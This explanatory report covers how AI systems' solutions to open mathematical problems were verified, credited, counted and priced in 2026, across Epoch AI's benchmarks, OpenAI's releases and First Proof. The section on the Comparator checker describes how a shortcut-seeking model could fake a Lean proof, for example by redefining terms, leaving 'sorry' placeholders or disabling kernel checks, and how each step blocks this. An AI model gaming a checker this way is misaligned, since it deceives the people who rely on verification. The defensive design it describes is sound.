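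Another problem on the list concerns elliptic curves, equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, mostly AI-based searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. A program can check such a record from 32 independent solutions. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and no single curve can prove that they don't.

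Checking that a record has been broken also reveals little about the quality of the idea behind it. Epoch marks a record-breaking problem as solved once somebody beats the original record, because that is the one people had worked hard to beat. Litt warns that only hindsight can show whether a model did something new or applied more computing to an old method. The elliptic curve searchers sifted through about 10¹⁹ candidates using a technique that Noam Elkies had introduced in 2006, though one of them, Samuel Li, found new surfaces on which to use it. A program that checks the curve would return the same result if the curve had come from a new theory.

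Some of Epoch's verifiers accept strong evidence instead of proof. For example, an algorithm could pass by factoring large numbers far faster than existing methods could. Epoch tries to make the verifiers strict enough that anything that passes is almost certain to be interesting, but it expects to have to adjust some of them.

### Problems that Epoch had to remove

Epoch AI tests its verifiers on problem variants with known solutions, and it adds a solution to the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it. Even so, the change log on its benchmark page records several mistakes.

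At the July launch, Epoch dropped two problems because their verifiers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough. The first was to find a surface with many singularities, points where it fails to be smooth. Epoch had already rewritten that prompt in June because the verifier did not work for one of the possible methods. The second was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by passing its string through itself exactly once. An algorithm is harder to check than a single object because it has to work for every knot, and a program can test it on only some of them.

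Epoch later removed a problem about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, numbers that arise in the study of symmetry. Epoch was no longer confident enough that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. A model could have worked on the problem indefinitely, and its failure would have shown nothing about its ability.

Epoch removed other problems because it judged them not important enough. In March it dropped a problem that an AI had solved, because it decided that no solution would be publishable in its own right. In July it dropped a question about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) because in hindsight the question was not notable enough. Both decisions may have been correct, but judges who already know that an AI has solved a problem may rate it lower than they would have beforehand, and a benchmark that drops problems for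 that reason will understate what AI has achieved. Bloom avoided this bias by committing to the importance of the 68 Erdős problems he chose before the models tried them.

### Who gets the credit

A verifier can't show who had the idea, so Epoch has to rely on what the solvers report. On 11 August it marked the M23 problem as solved by humans. At the time, Epoch counted a problem as solved by AI only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas. One of the six authors had said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions sharply, and another had written that some of the most important decisions were clearly human judgements.

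The next day Epoch marked the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI. A researcher at Anthropic had reported the solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch called its decision provisional and promised to revise it if the team's later reports showed that the people had contributed significantly to the core ideas.

By 16 September Epoch had seen several problems solved by people who actively directed an AI and probably would not have succeeded without it. It introduced a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously, and relabelled several problems. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions when a simple division between human and AI is needed. The M23 polynomial fits the new label well, so the same solution that was a human success under the August rule would be an AI success under the September advice.

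The log lists two solved problems by name, M23 and the Hadamard matrix, but its September entry mentions "several" solutions by people directing AI, so the total by then was at least three. The count depends on Epoch's rules for credit and removal as well as on what AI can do. In June, Epoch stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website, so readers there now see only the successful ones.

### How Comparator checks a Lean proof

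Formal proofs avoid the one-sidedness of verifiers. But Lean is a programming language, and a model that looks for shortcuts could write a file that compiles without proving anything. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore accept a solution only if it passes Comparator, a checker from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Comparator starts with two files, a trusted one that states the conjecture and an untrusted one from the model, and works roughly as follows:

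1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile, and the sandbox stops that code from interfering with the verdict.
2. It compares the theorem in the submission with the trusted statement, along with every definition that the statement depends on. A model that redefined "prime" to make a conjecture trivial would fail here.
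3. It lists the axioms that the proof uses and allows only Lean's three standard ones. Lean treats the placeholder "sorry" as an extra axiom, so an unfinished proof fails.
4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again from the beginning. Lean has a setting that turns off the kernel's checks during compilation, and this step makes that setting useless to a cheat.

Anyone who accepts the result still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. They also have to trust the statement, but they can read it themselves. *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, a project that checks one Lean proof about unit distances, directs readers to a single file that defines the number of unit distances and states the theorem.

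That file needs a close reading, because two different theorems could be called the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the number of unit-distance pairs among *n* points never exceeds *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C*. Alpöge found a one-page proof that, for every *C*, this bound fails for arbitrarily large *n*, and *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a Lean version of it. This theorem contradicts the 1946 formula but leaves open whether the exponent still falls towards 1, more slowly than Erdős thought. OpenAI's longer proof shows that for some arrangements the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Lean's public leaderboard for formalization, which also uses Comparator, includes this stronger version as one of its problems. The kernel would accept a correct proof of either statement, so a report that "Lean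 has checked the disproof" is incomplete unless it says which one was checked.

Some questions need adjusting before they fit the format. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours we need to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer was known to be 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom turned the question into three conjectures, one for each value. OpenAI's October release includes a paper arguing that five colours are not enough, which would disprove the first conjecture and leave the other two open.

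Checking answers with Lean also means that partial insight gets no credit. If someone proves that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, mathematicians might see nothing more to do on the conjecture for now, because the proof explains why nobody can settle it. The rules of FrontierMath Erdős give no credit for such a proof.

### What a formal proof costs

OpenAI's proof about unit distances is 18 pages long, and its Lean version is 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI attributes most of the extra length to one deep result that the proof uses. The paper could cite this result, but nobody had formalized it in Mathlib, so the Lean version had to include a derivation from first principles. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI produced the code by directing the company's model Sol for three weeks.

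The length of a proof on paper is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to formalize. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that formalized results on four other Erdős problems. Its proof for problem 1196 took 3,988 lines, about a three-hundredth of the unit distance proof, and its proof for problem 1051 took 8,513. A longer proof in a field that Mathlib covers well can be much easier to formalize than a short one that cites a theorem from a field it barely covers. An AI system called Gauss formalized a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions in about 120,000 lines, but Poiroux, who worked on it, told Scientific American that many areas still lack the building blocks.

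AI is taking over much of this work. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously and writing 13 million lines of code. Kevin Buzzard, who had led a project to do the same since 2024, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself. The result barely changed anyone's confidence in the theorem, since Buzzard already put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result is much better evidence that a proof can be formalized in Lean even when too few people are available to do the work.

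Formalization still takes money and time, which matters when a model has a fixed budget. If a model working under the rules of FrontierMath Erdős had found the unit distance argument in its first hour, it would have scored zero unless it could also formalize the missing theory with the money and time it had left. One reason Epoch AI gave for not using Lean in its other benchmark is that nobody can predict how much formalization a solution will need before knowing the solution. It also worried that Lean might contain obscure bugs that models could exploit. Bloom regards the two formats as complementary. He says that in many areas formalizing an argument is much harder than finding one that seems to work, and a benchmark with verifiers lets a model explore without having to formalize its arguments.

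### What experts add

When OpenAI announced the unit distance result on 20 May, nine mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had verified themselves. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), also traced the main ideas to earlier work and added their reflections. The Lean proof followed more than five weeks later. For this short argument about a famous problem, which leading specialists were eager to read, experts were faster than a computer and also explained the proof to other mathematicians.

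Few results attract that much attention, and experts make mistakes. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review. OpenAI had attempted all ten questions in the first round, and one attempt it first thought correct turned out to be wrong (PulseAugur, *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*). Even the person who wrote a proof can be unsure of it. In 2020, the Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze asked Buzzard whether Lean could check a proof of his that was so intricate he knew he might have missed something (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

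The larger problem is the number of proofs that now need readers. Litt describes a flood of AI-generated mathematics, much of which nobody has checked for errors, let alone for interesting ideas. First Proof's second round used 30 referees for 39 submissions. At that ratio, the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 would need about 550 referees.

### Corrections to OpenAI's October release

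OpenAI published Lean proofs for all ten results it announced in August, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that none contained a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The October release had results on 372 problems, but only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. That left roughly 216 results for people to check. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

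OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

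Together these corrections affected about 2% of the manuscripts. The true error rate could be considerably higher, because nobody could read 722 papers in four days. It could also be low for a release of this size, since so many mathematicians were looking for mistakes.

The withdrawals show how errors spread when new papers rely on one another. If each of three papers has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, a result that needs all three has about a 14% chance of failing. One of the most important papers in the release argues in 62 pages that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument depends on two other new results from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed.

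Results with a Lean proof are safe from sign errors, but people still have to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had done this for the release as a whole. Some statements take less work to check than others. The formal statement of the 7/8 theorem about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises further formalizations as it obtains them.

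By 29 October, 17 of the 68 Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's release. Bloom had chosen or reviewed a Lean statement of each one in August, when nobody had a proof, so a reader can compare OpenAI's statement of a problem with one that no solver helped select.

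## How often AI solves the open problems it tries

AI systems had solved many open problems by the autumn of 2026, but most of the evidence came from announcements of successes. To judge how likely a model is to solve the next problem, we need its success rate: the number of problems it solved divided by the number it attempted, failures included. Tao points out that little of the public evidence comes from controlled experiments. He lists what developers often leave out:

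- the problems their systems failed to solve
- the number of attempts
- how much people helped
- how much computing the work took
- how much of each solution was already in the literature

Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically compared models on the same problems. Without such a comparison, we can't tell which models are better or when AI first became able to solve a particular problem.

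### Ten solutions, but out of how many?

OpenAI didn't say how many problems its model had tried for its August release, so readers can't calculate the model's success rate. It called the ten results "a selection", all on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It published Lean proofs, an estimate of the cost and the model's own accounts of its thinking. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* complained that the company had reported its successes but not its failures or what the failures cost.

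The table shows what ten solutions would imply for different numbers of problems tried. The third column assumes the same model gets ten more problems of the same kind. The last column assumes every attempt costs $200, whether or not it succeeds.

| Problems tried | Success rate | Chance of solving at least one of the next ten | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 99.9% | $400 |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | $2,000 |
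| 500 | 2% | 18% | $10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 5% | $40,000 |

In the first row, a mathematician could reasonably hope the model would solve a favourite problem. In the last row, the model is useful mainly to someone who has a very long list of problems and doesn't mind which ones it solves.

The mathematics blogger Persiflage repeated a rumour in *OpenAI, updated* (2026) that the number is about 500. Persiflage found this plausible but didn't know how well informed the source was. A reader replied that OpenAI was also rumoured to have many unreleased results. If so, ten is too low a count of the successes, and we couldn't work out the success rate even if we knew the number of failures.

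The number of failures also affects how far we should trust a proof that nobody has checked. Suppose a model wrongly believes it has a proof for 1% of the problems it can't solve. We would expect almost no false proofs if it solves ten problems out of 20, but about 20 if it solves ten out of 2,000, so only a third of its announced solutions would be correct in the second case. Lean proofs rule out false proofs for the August results, provided that the formal statements are right.

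### How much people helped

OpenAI disclosed more about human help when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem is whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its staff made several important decisions.

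They set AI agents to work on every Millennium problem that was still open, along with a few others. On Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and other groups to disprove it. After about 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. The staff also used OpenAI's Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the Navier–Stokes solution 88 hours after the first agents started.

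OpenAI doesn't describe any person contributing a step of the argument. But people decided which problem should get most of the computing, and they revised that decision as results came in. An announcement that "AI solved Navier–Stokes" is accurate, but readers can't tell from it what would have happened if the agents had worked on the original list without human direction.

An account of a success can leave out much of the work done. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. More than half of the output therefore came from work on other problems, though some of that work produced the related solution that helped with Navier–Stokes.

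### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to close most of these gaps. Its 68 conjectures cover 65 problems, and Bloom included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with no human guidance and the usual limits of $300 and 72 hours.

The results published on 1 September covered five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. According to Epoch AI, every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget.

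Astra would have scored 4% if its prices had been lower. OpenAI hadn't published them at the time of the tests, so the testers calculated Astra's costs using Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that had seemed to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom then disallowed any solution that had cost more than $300 at the real prices, including a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. A fixed budget makes models comparable, but the score then depends on what the developer charges as well as what the model can do.

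Two solutions are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample from a larger pool, two successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 10%. A model with a true rate of 3% would solve none of the 68 about one time in eight.

Astra's lead over the other models is more solid than this suggests. Adamczewski and Bloom reran it on the same conjectures, often with larger budgets or a different setup, and every time it solved both of the conjectures it had solved originally. That makes ten successes in ten attempts, each for less than $300. If another model could solve these two as reliably, it would almost certainly have done so in the benchmark run.

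### What repeated attempts added

Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
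| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees contained in dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of numbers in which no two different groups add up to the same total, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that no fixed fraction works.

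Fourteen of the 20 attempts on these five conjectures succeeded. Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five on each, and all of them failed. The contrast is slightly exaggerated because the table includes only conjectures that were solved at least once. Still, 172 failures are strong evidence that this model could not solve most of the list at these budgets. If the attempts were independent, the average chance of success on those 56 conjectures was probably below 2% per attempt.

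Repeated attempts were an expensive way to find more solutions. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000. The further attempts added only two newly solved problems, 548 and 571, at about $100,000 each. Problem 1 doesn't count as new because Astra had already disproved it during the benchmark run, though over budget. Much of the money went to repeated failures, and nobody could have known in advance which two problems would be worth another try.

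The repeated solutions also provide some evidence against contamination. None of the 68 conjectures had a known solution in August, so Astra couldn't have memorized a complete one. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that its six disproofs of problem 74 use three different arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also use three. If Astra had been adapting a single forgotten argument from the literature, we would expect less variety.

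By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 problems, 25% of the list. This is not a newer score for any model, because Epoch AI counts a problem as solved whoever solved it, with or without AI and at any cost. The number still shows how quickly the situation changed, since Bloom had estimated in August that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

### The October release

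When OpenAI published its 722 papers on 372 problems, it also said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In August, it had not said how many problems it had given the model. OpenAI describes the model, which had already solved Navier–Stokes, as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

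Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%. But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, which lowers the rate to 5.9%. Another 27%, about 100 problems, have solutions only in special cases, and the remaining tenth have other partial results. Partial results can be worth publishing, but the lower rate is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a model will answer the question they ask.

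Leech and colleagues count 90 of the successes among the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, on a list ranked by AI. Even if OpenAI's model tried all 500, it obtained results on 18% of them, about twice its rate on the whole collection. It would be surprising if the most important problems were also the easiest. OpenAI may have spent more effort on them, or a problem's importance, at least as ranked by an AI, may be only weakly related to how hard it is for this model.

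OpenAI disclosed far less about individual results. Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most came from a single prompt given to a single agent, which suggests much less human steering than on Navier–Stokes. However, Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The result on the zeros of the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, so a single percentage covers problems that may have received very different amounts of effort.

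The rate also depends on how many of the proofs are correct. About 3,600 of the problems produced no announced result. If the model had accepted wrong proofs for just 1% as many problems, about 36 of the 372 announced results would be wrong. Fewer than half of the results have Lean proofs, which guard against such errors. Three results were withdrawn in the first four days, which barely changes the percentage but doesn't show how many errors remain.

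Leech and colleagues call the rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, for which they cite a social media post by Elliot Glazer. A model might solve 45% of a short list of promising problems and 9% of a collection of 4,000, so the lower rate doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become worse. The 45% is useful only with the list of problems it refers to, the number of attempts and the definition of a solution.

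### Why the rates can't be ranked

In an earlier study of Erdős problems, the number solved depends on what counts as a solution. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements then in the *Formal Conjectures* library, and it settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the library often splits a problem into parts or includes weaker and stronger variants. The nine statements belong to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four unambiguously solved. The answer to another depends on which definition of "density" Erdős had in mind.

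The table lists this study with the others that have a known or rumoured total. HorizonMath is Wang and colleagues' benchmark of mostly unsolved problems.

| Effort | Problems tried | Solved | Rate | How the problems were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% | Every Erdős statement in the library |
| HorizonMath, GPT-5.6 Sol | 113, most of them unsolved | 3 | About 3% | A program can check the answer |
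| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 3% | Bloom's most difficult and interesting |
| FrontierMath Erdős, four other models | 68 each | 0 | 0% | The same |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% | The same |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 500, by rumour | 10 | About 2%, by rumour | By OpenAI |
| OpenAI, October 2026, all results | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | By OpenAI |
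| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions only | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% | By OpenAI |

In the table, OpenAI's October model has a solve rate two or three times Astra's. It is probably the better model, but these rates can't establish that, because a different mix of problems could produce the same gap. Suppose a model solves 20% of neglected problems and 1% of well-studied ones. It would solve about 10% of an even mix of the two, but only about 3% of a list where one problem in ten was neglected.

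The rules for accepting an answer also differ. Astra had to formalize each solution within its budget. OpenAI's October results counted without a Lean proof, and a close numerical match is enough on HorizonMath.

Differences in the models' tools may matter less. In tests on the conjectures in *OEIS Open*, neither subagents nor a library of papers affected accuracy. Adamczewski and Bloom included both anyway, in case future models can make better use of them.

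### What a solution costs

Developers' figures for the cost of a solution usually leave out failed attempts. For example, OpenAI estimated that its ten August solutions cost $2,000 in total, an average of $200 each. (Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, read this as up to $2,000 per problem, but OpenAI's wording refers to the total.) The estimate also excludes the work of preparing the manuscripts and formalizing the proofs.

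For the October release, OpenAI said each result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking on average. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. If each of the 4,000 problems used the same amount of computing, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is roughly $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution.

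| What the figure includes | Cost per solution |
|---|---|
| August release, successes only | About $200 |
| October release, successes only | $100 to $1,000 |
| October release, if failures cost as much as successes | $1,100 to $11,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, Astra's failures included | About $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all of Astra's repeated attempts included | At least $44,000 |

The third row may be too low, because a successful attempt can stop early while a failed one continues to its limit. This happened with Astra on FrontierMath Erdős. But the FrontierMath Erdős figures also include the cost of writing each proof in Lean, which OpenAI's figures don't.

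Once failures are included, $200 is far too little to budget for a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that even $10,000 may be modest for an important open problem, since it would not pay a mathematician for long and would buy a result that deserves a paper in a good journal. But the $10,000 is an average over a whole list of problems. Astra failed repeatedly on most of the conjectures it tried, so someone who spends that much on the one problem they care about will usually get nothing.

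### What a comparable rate would need

To compare two models fairly, a tester has to fix the list of problems and decide what will count as a solution before either model starts. Both models need the same number of attempts, the same budget and tools, and no human help, and the tester has to report every outcome. FrontierMath Erdős meets these conditions, so its scores of 3% and 0% can be compared with each other, though not with OpenAI's 9.3%.

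Comparing models fairly gets harder once people have solved some of the problems, because published solutions enter the training data of later models. So far this hasn't affected FrontierMath Erdős. Among models tested by 29 October, the latest training cutoff that a developer has published is June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. For later models, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing the problems solved before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

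Removing solved problems deals with contamination but introduces a selection effect. Astra's two successes would be among the first problems removed, and its score would fall from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 66, though Astra hadn't changed. A newer model that solved just one of the remaining problems would then appear to beat it. The remaining problems would also be harder on average.

A tester with several thousand open problems could reduce this bias by dividing them at random into batches and using a fresh batch for each generation of models. The batches would be about equally difficult, so an older model's score would still be a fair comparison. With 500 problems per batch, a model that solves 9% would solve about 45 and one that solves 3% about 15, a difference too large to be luck. But the tester would have to use the later batches before other people's AI systems solved the easier problems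 in them.

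## Separating openness from difficulty

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of the curated problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, and Adamczewski and Bloom reported that a pre-release version had solved 3% of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Three other models have scores on both tests, and the gaps are almost as large.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (curated) | FrontierMath Erdős (open) |
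|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0% |

The two sets of problems differ not only in openness but also in difficulty, in what counts as an answer, in the use of Lean and in budget, so we can't attribute the gap to openness alone.

### What else differs between the two tests

Difficulty is the most obvious confound. The hardest Tier 4 problems take a specialist days, whereas mathematicians had tried and failed for decades to solve many of the Erdős problems that Bloom picked. Ideally we would also test Astra on curated problems that took people decades to solve, but their solutions are famous, so they are probably in a model's training data.

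Tier 4 requires only a correct final value, but an Erdős problem requires a complete proof or disproof in Lean. In MathArena's September tests, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 91.5% of ordinary research questions but proved only 35.8% of recent theorems in Lean. If requiring Lean proofs lowered Astra's Tier 4 score by the same ratio, it would fall from 97.6% to about 38%. The estimate is crude because MathArena's two tests used different problems, but it suggests that Lean and the need for a proof could explain much of the gap between Tier 4 and the Erdős problems and still leave a more than tenfold difference.

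The open problems had larger budgets. Epoch AI's usual limit for FrontierMath is a million tokens per attempt, which would cost at most $50 at Astra's price for output. The limit for an Erdős problem was $300, and because of the pricing mistake, Astra's failed attempts used nearly twice as much. But Epoch AI lets models search the web during Tier 4, while the Erdős attempts ran offline with a library of papers that ended in 2022. OpenAI's figure is also Astra's best score at any effort setting.

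### Open conjectures that nobody chose for their difficulty

If openness itself were the obstacle, models should also do badly on ordinary open conjectures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a random sample of 200 conjectures, each from a different mathematics paper posted since February 2026. Before the sample was drawn, language models removed conjectures that were not really open. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. Each later model was given the earlier attempts.

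| Model | Conjectures tried | Claimed proofs | Claimed counterexamples | Share resolved, if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 18% |

The models produced claimed solutions to 125 of the 200, and 84% of these, about half of the sample, survived a check by a new instance of the same model. The median cost of each pass was less than two dollars. No expert has checked the solutions, so the share actually solved could be much lower.

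Many of the conjectures were also easy to refute as written. The counterexamples included the trivial group, which has only one element, and a network with a single point. Jenne and colleagues suspect that some authors meant to exclude such cases but forgot to say so. A model classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived the check as ones a specialist would routinely try. Counterexamples made up 56% of the claimed solutions here, compared with 21% of the October results that OpenAI released, according to Leech and colleagues. A random open conjecture seems much more likely to be false for a dull reason than one that OpenAI thought worth trying.

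Models do far better on these conjectures than on Bloom's, even with a generous allowance for errors and misstatements. Both sets are open, so the difficulty of the problems and the format of the answer must matter a great deal.

For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August to choose 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, a field that uses the methods of calculus to study shapes. After the researchers removed problems that had already been solved or were badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of them, but it solved nine, or 10%.

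This was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero on Bloom's list, but far below its 83.0% on Tier 4, even though the model had picked problems it predicted it could solve. Khaitan and colleagues found that it repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. For example, it would show that a conjecture followed from some other inequality, then fail to prove the inequality. At least one such route is known to work on a curated problem, because the problem's author has completed it, whereas on an open problem the last step may be as hard as the original question.

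The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

### First Proof

First Proof comes closest to a middle case between the two FrontierMath tests. Its contributors have solved the questions but not published the solutions, so a model can't look up the answers, but anyone attempting the questions can be confident that each has a short proof.

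The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, the ten questions were lemmas, small results that mathematicians prove on the way to larger ones. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the organizers, complained that people at AI companies had written almost all the papers about using language models in mathematics, which made the papers look like advertising. The organizers gave everyone a week to work on the questions, but didn't grade the solutions or verify that the AI systems had worked alone.

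OpenAI attempted proofs for all ten questions and considered at least five likely to be correct. It disclosed that people had selected the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that staff had arranged an exchange between its model and ChatGPT to check and polish the proofs. It conceded that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported solving two of the problems, subject to an audit, and warned that one prompt was not enough.

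The rules barred people from giving mathematical help, but several other submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations between mathematicians and models. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organizer, asked how anyone could judge how much of such a solution came from the mathematicians.

For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves. Each of four systems received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return written proofs, with no further input. Two or three specialists refereed each proof without knowing which system had produced it. A proof passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

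*First Proof Second Batch* reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. Two more received a proof that might be repairable with substantial work, and no system made real progress on the remaining problem, a question in metric geometry. The cost for all ten problems ranged from $117 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to $4,799 for a UCLA harness that called the same model many times.

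The organizers chose these problems partly because models failed on them. Contributors first gave each candidate problem to several models for up to 30 minutes, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not one of the models tested, so this selection effect applies less directly to it than to the weaker models that were.

Systems did best when a question resembled something already in the literature. Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a question similar to a theorem he had published, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. One followed his paper line by line in places, including its labels, without citing it. But one system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. None of these questions had a published answer, but some were close to questions that did, and that may affect whether a model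 succeeds more than whether the exact question is open.

The third batch, in October, included GPT-6 Astra, so we can compare its results on all three kinds of problem. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a mean of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. The negative marks gave systems a reason to submit nothing instead of a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the ten problems.

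| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | First Proof, third batch | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's result | 40 of 41 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 68 |
| Does anyone have a solution? | Yes | Yes, unpublished | No |
| Assurance about length | None | At most 12 pages | None |
| What the model submits | A final value | A written proof | A Lean proof or disproof |
| Who or what marks it | A program | Two or three referees | Comparator and Lean's kernel |
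| Web search | Allowed | On | Off |
| Cost or limit | A million tokens per attempt in Epoch AI's setup | $36 for all ten | $300 per attempt |

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil did best, solving nine of the ten problems. ProofCouncil is a harness that used Astra along with other models, and it cost $1,888. Every problem was solved correctly by at least one system. Humanize, built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, but Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the batches because the problems and the scoring had changed.

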